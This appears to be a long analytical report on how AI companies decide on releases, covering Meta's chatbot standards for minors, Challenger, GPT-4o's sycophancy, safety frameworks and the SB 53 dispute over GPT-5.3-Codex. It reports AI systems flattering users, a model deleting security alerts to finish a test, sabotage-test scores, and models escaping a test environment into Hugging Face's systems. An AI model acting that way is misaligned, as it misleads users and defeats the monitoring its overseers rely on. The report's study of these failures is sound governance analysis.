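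A calculation with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose a reviewer who reads a passage with children in mind has a 70% chance of noticing that it is dangerous. If four such reviewers work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. If only one of the four reads it that way, the chance is 30%. If all four read less carefully because they trust the others, and each has only a 20% chance of noticing, the chance rises to 0.8⁴, or about 41%, even though the document carries the same four approvals as in the other cases.

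One remedy is to make a named person answerable for each question, as Waymo does by giving each of its safety methods an owner. Meta could have required one such person to confirm that the passages on minors were safe for minors. It is unclear whether the "public policy" staff who approved the rulebook included Meta's child safety team.

### The objections of Meta's safety staff

Some of Meta's staff had thought about the substance. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued the company in December 2023 over its failure to protect children on Facebook and Instagram. A January 2026 filing in that case made public some internal messages from early 2024, when Meta was releasing its AI companions.

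Several messages concerned adults who might create romantic characters under 18. Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think such a product was "advisable or defensible", according to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block it because it sexualised minors. A message from an unnamed employee in February 2024 suggests that Zuckerberg also wanted to block it.

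There was less agreement about what minors themselves could do with the chatbots. The same employee reported that Zuckerberg wanted to stop "explicit" conversations with at least the younger teenagers, which left open whether the chatbots could be romantic with them. According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, he thought Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed" and should stress choice and non-censorship, and he wanted to let adults have "racier" conversations.

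In March, two employees discussed "Romance AI chatbots" that under-18s would be able to use. One wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for a control to let parents turn the AI off, but that the generative AI group's leaders had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, feared that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the companions. He asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that.

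New Mexico argued that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its safety staff's recommendations. Stone accused the state of cherry-picking documents to give a false picture. He said that even those documents showed Zuckerberg directing staff to keep explicit chatbots from younger users and to stop adults from creating underage romantic ones. According to Benzinga, Stone later wrote on X that the documents contradicted the Reuters headline.

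Stone is right about those two instructions, but they do not cover romantic conversations that stop short of being explicit, and they do not explain the refusal of parental controls. The evidence against Zuckerberg on parental controls consists of one employee's account of what other managers said he had decided. Reuters noted that the documents cited in the filing included no messages written by Zuckerberg. The record is also incomplete. *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit*, a Business Insider report, describes the state's allegation that Meta refused to produce all its chatbot records. Meta's lawyers replied that the records were irrelevant and fell outside an earlier court order.

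Meta has since changed its position on parental controls and announced new ones in October 2025. In January 2026 it said it would stop teenagers from using its AI characters until a new version was ready. Teenagers could still use its general AI assistant, according to Fine Day Radio's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters*.

The dispute was about how much Meta should restrict a product that it wanted people to use. The messages suggest that differences in vocabulary were not the main problem, since Sinha, Davis and Clegg stated their objections plainly. If senior managers had already decided to ban only "explicit" conversations, later reviewers may have considered the question of romance with teenagers settled and approved examples on that basis. But none of the reported messages shows anyone deciding that a chatbot could speak romantically to an eight-year-old, and the examples with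 younger children may have got through because nobody examined them.

### What the internal tests measured

When the case came to trial in February 2026, the state's lawyers presented the results of Meta's own red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful replies. Axios' *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots* reports that the chatbots failed to protect minors from sexual exploitation in 66.8% of these tests, according to an internal report dated 6 June 2025. The failure rate was 63.6% for a category that included violent crime, sex-related crime and hate, and 54.8% for suicide and self-harm. Damon McCoy, a professor at New York University who testified about the results, said he would not want anyone under 18 to be exposed to some of these conversations.

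Meta replied that, after seeing these results, it did not launch the product. The figures therefore do not show how often teenagers received such replies. Testers also choose prompts they expect to cause trouble. If Meta's account is right, the tests served their purpose by stopping a release.

The figures also depend on Meta's rules, because testers counted violations of the company's own content policies. Suppose testers pose as a 14-year-old in 100 conversations, and the chatbot becomes sexually explicit in 30 and romantic but not explicit in another 20. Its failure rate is 50% if the rules forbid both, but 30% if they allow romance. Meta removed the rulebook's passages on romance with children two months after the date of the test report. If the testers used the earlier version, they would have passed some replies that Meta now calls erroneous. Markey asked whether they used that version.

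### Did the rulebook work as a boundary object?

The word "acceptable" made approval easier because each department could read it in its own way. A lawyer could take it to mean that a reply was legal, a policy officer that Meta could defend it, and an engineer that the model could produce it. The caveat that acceptable replies were not necessarily ideal also helped, because someone who disliked an example could still accept it as a minimum.

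But Star's concept also requires each group to make the shared version precise for its own work. The trappers and biologists at the Berkeley museum had separate work to do, while Meta's departments were all working on one product. A department's own reading of "acceptable", such as the lawyer's, made no difference unless it changed an example, because a contractor training the chatbot had to turn the word into a decision to pass or fail a reply, and a child would receive the result.

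The flexibility therefore hid a choice between several standards. A reply can be lawful without being good for a child, and it can be less harmful than the worst reply and still be something Meta should not offer. The early messages were closer to what Lee calls negotiating artifacts, because they showed the disagreement. A contractor reading the finished rulebook would have seen only the word "acceptable", and not that the head of child safety policy had called a related product indefensible.

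This criticism applies to the passages on minors. Reuters described only part of a very long document, and the format may have worked well elsewhere. The examples probably helped contractors who had to decide whether a violent picture went too far.

### The verdict and the order on chatbots

The New Mexico jury had to decide whether Meta had misled people about the risks of its platforms, not whether the rulebook was sound. Meta's lawyer told the jurors that the company had repeatedly warned users that harmful content gets through and "did not deceive anyone" (Poritz, 2026, *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial*). On 24 March 2026 the jury found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, a total of $375 million.

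A judge then heard the state's claim that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. He ruled for the state on 6 August, and the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) requires Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund for prevention and treatment. Most of the judgment concerns Instagram and Facebook more generally, and it does not discuss the chatbot standards, but the judge did criticise how Meta had defended its chatbots. He wrote that the company had spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers get round its safety tools, yet expressed "exasperated surprise" that they did not use the chatbots as intended.

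The judge ordered Meta to "prohibit and prevent" romantic or sexualised interactions between its chatbots and users under 18 in New Mexico. Meta must also stop adults there from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such an interaction with a minor. The order lasts five years, but that term pauses during an appeal if Meta pays a bond. Meta has said it will appeal, and ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) notes that the company has no deadline for introducing the measures.

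Later in August, Meta settled with 51 other attorneys general over child safety. Torrez told Fortune (2026) that the settlement was weaker than what his state had won in court, and that he had hoped it would directly ban romantic chatbot interactions with minors.

The New Mexico order moves the limit from "explicit" to "romantic", which is much closer to what the safety staff had wanted. It also requires Meta to prevent romantic conversations, so a written prohibition will not be enough. The judge rejected the state's proposals for Meta's algorithms as "vague and aspirational", but did not define "romantic". Meta's staff will have to decide whether a chatbot may help a 16-year-old write a love poem to a classmate, or read Romeo's lines while she rehearses Juliet's. They will probably settle such cases by writing more examples of acceptable and unacceptable replies. If the state disagrees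 with the limit they set, it can ask the court to intervene.

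## The release decision: whose evidence counts and who can say no

In a release review, an organisation decides whether a system may go into use. Technical staff bring test results, legal staff advise on what laws and company promises allow, and people who have tried the system describe how it behaved. Based on this, an adviser or committee makes a recommendation, which someone with authority accepts or rejects, and someone records the decision and the reasons. Waymo uses a version of this process, with twelve criteria and a Safety Board.

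Engineers can cite a failure rate and lawyers can cite a clause, but someone who has spent two days using a system may only be able to say that something about it bothers them. Reviewers often decide how much weight to give such a remark long before they hear it, by setting rules for what counts as a proper argument.

### The night before the Challenger launch

The best-known study of such a rule is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), in which the sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructs the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA by teleconference not to launch.

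The engineers were worried about the cold. They expected the rings to be at about 29°F (−2°C) at launch, and the coldest previous flight had been at 53°F (12°C). Roger Boisjoly had inspected the boosters from that flight and found thick black soot behind a ring, which meant gas had got past it. NASA's managers replied that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly thought the soot from the cold flight looked much worse, but he couldn't quantify his concern when the managers asked him to, and could say only that the cold was "away from goodness".

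Vaughan explains that NASA's engineers and managers expected technical recommendations to be based on numbers, and treated observation and intuition as too subjective. This standard usually helped safety, since it also applied to engineers who wanted to launch. That night it counted against the people asking for a delay. Thiokol's managers asked to talk privately, and one of them told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided in favour of launching, without giving the engineers a vote.

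Numbers that supported Boisjoly did exist. Inspectors had examined the boosters from 23 earlier flights and found damaged or leaking O-rings in these joints on seven of them. Four of the 23 flights had taken place below 65°F (18°C), and all four were among the seven. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of this would have been:

C(7,4) ÷ C(23,4) = 35 ÷ 8,855 ≈ 0.4%

This calculation also requires the flights without damage, but the discussion that night concentrated on flights with damage. It benefits from hindsight too, because choosing the dividing line afterwards can make a pattern look stronger than it is. Still, the engineers had more evidence than they managed to present in a few hours.

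Vaughan also traced how engineers came to accept damage to the rings in the years before the launch. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings. When engineers found erosion after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they analysed it, concluded that the ring had a margin of safety and a second ring behind it, and accepted the risk. They then compared later damage with the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. She concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules, with documents and signatures at every level of review, although she had expected to find that they broke them to keep to the schedule.

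Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, objected in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan should have explained the launch by power rather than culture. He thought managers under pressure to launch had overruled engineers who understood the danger. The teleconference supports him, since one NASA manager asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April, and the engineers had no vote. But his objection explains less about the preceding years, when Thiokol's own engineers repeatedly judged the joint acceptable. Analysing all 23 flights would have given the engineers a better argument, but their managers could still have overruled them.

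### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them, praised poor ideas and encouraged their anger or doubts. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy here means telling people what they want to hear.

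The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as a reward signal in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the update did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, which it informally calls a "vibe check". Some of these testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but none of the release tests measured it. OpenAI had to weigh a few subjective warnings against favourable test results. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

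The testers were in much the same position as Boisjoly, but the figures were inadequate for a different reason. Thiokol's engineers had relevant figures that they had not put together, while OpenAI's figures measured whether users liked the model. People tend to like agreeable answers, so a trial of this kind will probably favour a more flattering model, and the flattery partly explains OpenAI's good result.

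A tester's unease is not always enough reason to stop a release. OpenAI has not published how often its testers raise concerns about updates that turn out to be fine. Suppose, with invented figures, that testers find eight of twenty updates odd and two of those eight prove harmful. Blocking all eight would also hold back six good updates. But a vague complaint can justify a few days' work to find its cause, and in this case somebody might have written a test for flattery.

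OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when the test scores were good. Someone would have to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch, weighing testers' impressions alongside the scores. The company also promised tests for sycophancy, an optional early trial for users willing to give feedback, and announcements of even minor updates. These changes give testers' impressions a formal place in the decision, but OpenAI did not explain how many worried testers could stop a launch, or who would judge whether their concerns were serious enough.

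### The published procedures

Flattery also fell outside OpenAI's most formal release procedure, which covers only the most serious dangers. Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set the safeguards a model needs based on its dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025, tracks whether a model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research. The company handles persuasion and emotional effects on users under other policies.

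Under the framework, technical staff first set "indicative thresholds", which are test scores that suggest a model may have become dangerous. They then run automated tests and write a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reads the report and can ask for deeper investigation, for instance by outside experts. If the group finds that the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the risk that remains.

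The group then makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without its participation, so the group cannot, in the framework's wording, "filibuster". The board of directors can reverse a decision. OpenAI promises to keep the reports, the group's decision and its reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary.

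Test scores inform the group's decision but don't settle it, because the framework calls for "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Reviewers may therefore take seriously a concern that no score reflects, which could help someone in the position of the GPT-4o testers, but they can also explain away a bad score. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that in risk management an organisation usually sets the criteria for acceptable risk before analysing the risk and comparing it with those criteria. OpenAI follows this order for its indicative thresholds. But the acceptance criterion for release is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and reviewers have to decide what is sufficient when the model is already finished.

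They may also consider which comparable models other companies have already released. This is reasonable up to a point, because a model adds less danger if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere. But Vaughan's study suggests caution, because each company could accept a little more risk by comparing its model with the last one that somebody accepted. OpenAI may lower its safeguards in response to another developer's release only if it publicly acknowledges the change, keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and judges that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise.

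Legal staff have a larger role under a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law. They oversee changes to the document and check whether the company follows it. Before release, OpenAI must write down why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and which foreseeable developments would undermine that justification. Recording these developments is useful because it helps later reviewers see when to reopen the decision. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework is still the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

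OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. An advisory group may check these decisions, and a board committee oversees them. According to a Japanese press report, the company may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is not good enough (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

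The staff stage gives operators a regular way to inform the release decision. Employees use the model for their ordinary work, and OpenAI considers what they observe when deciding whether to release it publicly. Its staff also review the alerts that monitoring software raised during this period. But employees of an AI company are unusual users. Although they can easily notice when a model ignores an instruction while writing code, they are badly placed to notice how it affects a lonely teenager. The stage also exposes the company to risk before the public review, because the model can now reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code.

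The November document also uses safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published two months earlier, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still writing a framework for them. It doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

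Google DeepMind had already made safety cases a condition of release in version 3 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). Once a model reaches a "critical capability level", the company cannot release it generally until the appropriate internal governance body finds the safety case adequate. The framework also extends such reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

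Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in 2025, staff wrote reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made the final decision on release. They shared it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors. Version 3, from February 2026, moved much of the argument into Risk Reports, which Anthropic promised to publish every three to six months and, in some circumstances, to submit to outside reviewers. A periodic report can cover how several models add to the company's overall risk, which a review of a single release may miss, but it may appear months before or after the release a reader wants to know about.

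On paper, Google DeepMind's rule is the hardest to get round, because a model can't be released until the governance body approves it, but outsiders know little about how that body decides. OpenAI describes its advisers' role in more detail, and that role is clearly only to advise. At all three companies, the people who make the final decision normally work for the company that wants to release the model.

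### Who has said no

The board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, which can demand further precautions or halt a release. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware required the company's directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, in decisions about safety and security.

The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had also delayed a model on many other occasions. He reported no pushback. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes this testimony, calls it encouraging but notes that the public does not know which models were involved or why the committee intervened.

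Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do this work reliably. Its members are part-time and, as far as anyone outside can tell, have no staff of their own for overseeing OpenAI. All the nonprofit's directors except Kolter also sit on the company's board. The committee therefore depends on people at the company to tell it when something is wrong. Not For Private Gain does not know whether anyone told the committee about earlier containment failures before July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. The group criticizes the restructuring, but OpenAI could easily answer its question about staffing with a number.

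Anyone who wants to refuse a release also needs a standard to cite. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model was the first to reach "Critical", the framework's highest level, for cybersecurity. OpenAI had promised in the framework to provide an update before any model reached that level, and Not For Private Gain points out that none had appeared. The company still responded to the threshold by pausing some of its work on Astra and adding safeguards. But staff were choosing the safeguards for this level when they already had a model they wanted to release. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company acknowledged in August that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building.

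Reviewers also depend on whoever writes the reports. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

Evidence can come from outside the company. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring on site. The arrangement includes procedures for resolving disputes and publishing results. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An assessor with good access and the right to publish can make a bad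 release embarrassing, but that is a weaker power than being able to block it.

### The disputed legal advice of 2023

Someone who wants to avoid a refusal can also argue that no review is necessary. OpenAI and its investor Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed models before release. Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), reports that in 2023 he told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need the board's review. When Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, he reportedly denied saying so.

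Hagey also reports an earlier episode, from the winter of 2022. Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one.

The account of the legal advice reportedly comes from screenshots of Murati's messages, which the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, passed to directors before they dismissed Altman in November 2023. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said that most of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati and acknowledged relying on second-hand knowledge for some of his accusations. His testimony weakens him as an independent witness but does not contradict Murati, who took part in both conversations. Altman returned within days. The law firm WilmerHale later investigated the dismissal. In its March 2024 summary of the findings,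 OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and said that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The summary did not address the exchange about GPT-4 Turbo.

This may have been a misunderstanding, since a lawyer's remark about one feature or contract can easily become "legal says it's fine" when a colleague repeats it. Either way, Murati discovered the discrepancy only because she asked the lawyer herself. Ethics staff in the interview studies valued lawyers because a single legal objection could overrule several executives. Supposed legal permission can have as much force, and people have less reason to check it when it lets them get on with their work. A written opinion, addressed to the reviewers and signed by the lawyer, would have removed most of the doubt.

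OpenAI's current framework improves on this in one respect. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews covered models, makes the final decision. People can still disagree about what the framework requires for a covered model, as they did over GPT-5.3-Codex in 2026. Company leaders can also still decide without the group.

### Whether the person who signs understands

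A review can have good evidence, a written record and an independent committee, and still fail because the person making the decision doesn't understand the argument. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that safety cases used to offer some protection against this. A good one was evidence that somebody understood the system, since people needed that understanding to write it. That connection has weakened partly because companies are under pressure to release models quickly, which leaves less time for scrutiny. Staff also increasingly use AI to write the documents, and a language model can produce a coherent safety case that nobody in the company could defend without its help.

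Even a sound safety case offers limited help to someone who can't follow its argument. In an invented example, a safety case concludes that criminals cannot get past a model's safeguards because ten experts each spent 40 hours trying and failed. This assumes that real attackers will make no more effort than the experts did. A chief executive who reads only the conclusion may approve the model for a small group of known customers, for which the case is adequate, and a month later approve it for everyone, without realizing that the case doesn't cover attackers who can keep trying for a year.

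Barrett and colleagues propose two documents to make such gaps visible. One, the "Understanding Basis", explains why the available understanding is good enough for the decision. Its writers must show that the argument is coherent, rests on facts, and fits what outside sources report, or explain any mismatch with those sources. They must also list its "felicitous falsehoods", the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for simplifications that are not strictly true but are true enough for the purpose. These would include the 40-hour limit on attackers.

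In the "Personal Understanding Statement", the decision-maker claims to understand four things well enough to decide: the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why the company has framed the decision this way. For each, they must show they can explain it, reason with it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it, and revise their view. For example, an assessor might ask the chief executive what would happen to the conclusion if attackers had a year. The decision-maker also records what they do not understand and whether it matters. Nobody can master every technical detail of a modern AI system, so the method lets decision-makers rely on other people when they can justify doing so.

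The statement also has a place for "felt unease", which the decision-maker treats as a prompt to look for a flaw in the argument. Something like this could have helped the GPT-4o testers, because OpenAI would have had to find out what was bothering them before the launch, even if it didn't believe them.

The method is at an early stage. The researchers applied it to a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people, and to the argument that building superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They found that the exercise changed the safety argument and even the design of the robotics company's system, because weak points in the team's understanding led to new precautions. They also devised tests for decision-makers, but nobody has taken them yet. A chief executive's staff could coach him on the questions, perhaps with the same language model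 that wrote the safety case. The researchers don't establish who could make him take the test or what would happen if he failed.

Better understanding would not have been enough at Thiokol. Lund, the vice president for engineering, could explain the engineers' reasoning. That evening he had presented NASA with the recommendation not to launch himself, and had defended it when NASA was unhappy with it. He still changed his vote when his colleagues asked him to think like a manager.

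## When the wording of a commitment becomes binding

OpenAI wrote its Preparedness Framework for its own use, and for two years it could reinterpret or ignore it with little legal risk. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, now requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Within six weeks, a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law, in a dispute over a condition that appears in one column of a table in the framework but not in the next.

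### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, also called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, leaves most decisions about safety to the companies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), calls the bill's approach "very light-touch". The main duties apply to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework that explains how it handles catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

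In the framework, the developer has to explain, among other things, how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what precautions it then takes, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. Legislators let each company choose its own thresholds and precautions, provided that it keeps to them.

A company may also change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless it makes them reasonably and in good faith. As the committee describes the bill, this exception applies only to those statements and does not excuse a failure to comply.

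Late amendments removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Even for the smallest company with these duties, $1 million is only 0.2% of annual revenue. Most of the law's force therefore probably comes from publicity, the prospect of an investigation, and its protection for certain employees who report violations.

The law also affects who can say what a framework means. OpenAI (2023) called the first version of its framework a "living document" and expected to revise it as staff learned more. An engineer who finds an unclear sentence can ask the colleague who wrote it. A lawyer usually starts from the published words, because outsiders rely on them and can't question the author. Companies have to turn the legal phrases in the EU's AI Act into engineering tasks, whereas SB 53 turns phrases that engineers wrote into legal duties,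 even if nobody chose them with a court in mind.

### The clause and its missing condition

A table in the Preparedness Framework lists, for each kind of danger, the capability that triggers concern, the risk it creates and the safeguards OpenAI requires. A model reaches the "High" level for cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

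The risk column lists two dangers at this level. Criminals could carry out many more attacks, and the model could get past the sandboxes and monitoring that OpenAI uses to control it. According to the table, the second danger arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

For "large-scale internal deployment", the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment, meaning a model that acts against its developers' intentions. The column does not mention autonomy.

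In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, calls the framework's wording "ambiguous" and says readers might think that every model at this level needs the misalignment safeguards before staff use it widely. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only for models that also have long-range autonomy. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, so it concluded that the framework did not require the safeguards.

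Both sides can cite the table. In OpenAI's favour, a safeguard presumably exists to deal with the risk listed beside it, and the only risk in that row that comes from the model's own behaviour depends on autonomy. But whoever wrote the row included that condition under risks and left it out under safeguards, where a reader will look to find out what OpenAI must do.

A second table, on capabilities that OpenAI is still researching, doesn't settle the matter. Its row on long-range autonomy requires a misalignment report for any model that is High in any of the main categories. This could mean every such model or, because the row is about long-range autonomy, only those that also have that capability.

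An appendix lists claims that OpenAI may use to show that it is protected against a misaligned model. One is that the model can't act autonomously, and the evidence would be tests of long-range autonomy. On the critics' reading, OpenAI can satisfy the requirement this way, but it has to demonstrate the lack of autonomy in a Safeguards Report that the Safety Advisory Group reviews. On OpenAI's reading, no report is required if the model lacks autonomy. The two readings therefore place the burden of proof differently, which makes a large difference when the tests are poor.

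### Judging autonomy by proxy

OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust evaluations or threshold for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which measures how well a model completes tasks using a computer's command line.

A model's performance on short tasks can be a misleading guide to its performance on long ones. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the task. It will finish a 50-step task about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰) but a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. A second model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish the short task about 95% of the time and the long one about 61%. A 50-step test would make the second model look somewhat better, although only the second could plausibly run a long operation alone. Real models can also notice and correct their mistakes, which makes it even harder to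 predict performance on long tasks from short ones.

The system card contains evidence on both sides. In simulated attacks on computer networks, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, up from 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI thought the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one scenario, the model set off so many alerts that the system stopped it from finishing. It found a key in a log, used it to delete the alerts, then completed the task. After staff fixed this flaw, the model kept trying similar methods without success. Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it make progress on difficult problems after tens of hours of analysis.

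The security company Irregular tested the model on attacks that required planning over several stages and recovering from unexpected changes, and the model solved none of them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of covert behaviour. It also found that the model was better than GPT-5.2 at sabotaging AI research when told to, scoring 0.88 out of 1 compared with 0.75. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on what a model cannot do. OpenAI made this kind of argument about autonomy. However, Apollo's tasks were short and did not test whether the model could evade detection in real conditions.

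An OpenAI spokesperson said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in the proxy tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The framework allows the group to use such judgement, which was needed because no good test was available. But the judgement now also helped determine whether OpenAI had a legal duty. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group, and the system card does not give the group's reasoning on this point.

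OpenAI also dealt with uncertainty differently in each half of the condition. It labelled the model High for cybersecurity as a precaution, without definitive evidence, because it couldn't rule that level out. For autonomy, it treated the lack of evidence as a reason to do nothing further under the clause. There is a practical case for the difference, since a company that assumed its models had every capability it couldn't measure would need the strictest safeguards for almost all of them. But OpenAI doesn't make this case in the system card, which describes the two capabilities as dangerous in combination.

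If the critics' reading was right, OpenAI would have had to strengthen its monitoring or prove its case some other way before using the model widely. The company monitored staff use of its coding models, but only by reviewing activity after it had happened. It said this kind of monitoring could not prevent harm well enough for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, though it thought the monitoring suggested that the model had little tendency to misbehave.

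### The accusation and OpenAI's reply

The Midas Project, the watchdog that made the accusation, argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy. It pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of companies, which can adopt any plan they like and change it, as long as they do not break it or lie about it.

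Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, which had sponsored the bill, rejected OpenAI's claim that its criteria were ambiguous. After reading the documents, he thought the company was making that claim instead of updating the criteria before the release or admitting that it had not followed them.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The model had completed the company's full testing and governance process, and the system card explained how OpenAI read the clause. The California attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny any investigation.

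The complaint about timing has merit whichever reading is correct. OpenAI knew about the problem by the time it published the system card, and SB 53 would have let it revise the framework first and publish its reasons. Instead, it explained its intended meaning in a report on one model and promised to clarify the framework later. OpenAI had no material change to publish if that explanation only restated what the framework had always meant, but if it changed the meaning, the company had released a model under a rule it had not yet adopted.

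OpenAI disclosed its reading, and outsiders could challenge it within days. This would help OpenAI argue that it had acted in good faith when it said it had complied, but it would help less in showing that it had complied. When the parties to a contract disagree about an ambiguous term, courts sometimes adopt the reading less favourable to whoever drafted it. It is unclear whether a court would treat a framework under SB 53 the same way, but it would have a reason to, because the company writes the rule, applies it and benefits if it is vague.

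The question came up again after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, another AI company, where two newer OpenAI models had reportedly worked alone for days. Johnston told Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, that these models clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were now. Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later said the company had not been monitoring the escaped model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

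The incident was close to the danger described in the disputed row, because a model with strong hacking skills had got past the company's own controls and continued without direction. It doesn't prove that OpenAI misjudged GPT-5.3-Codex, an older and weaker model. Even on the critics' reading, the clause might not have required monitoring in July, because it concerns large-scale internal deployment and these models were being tested.

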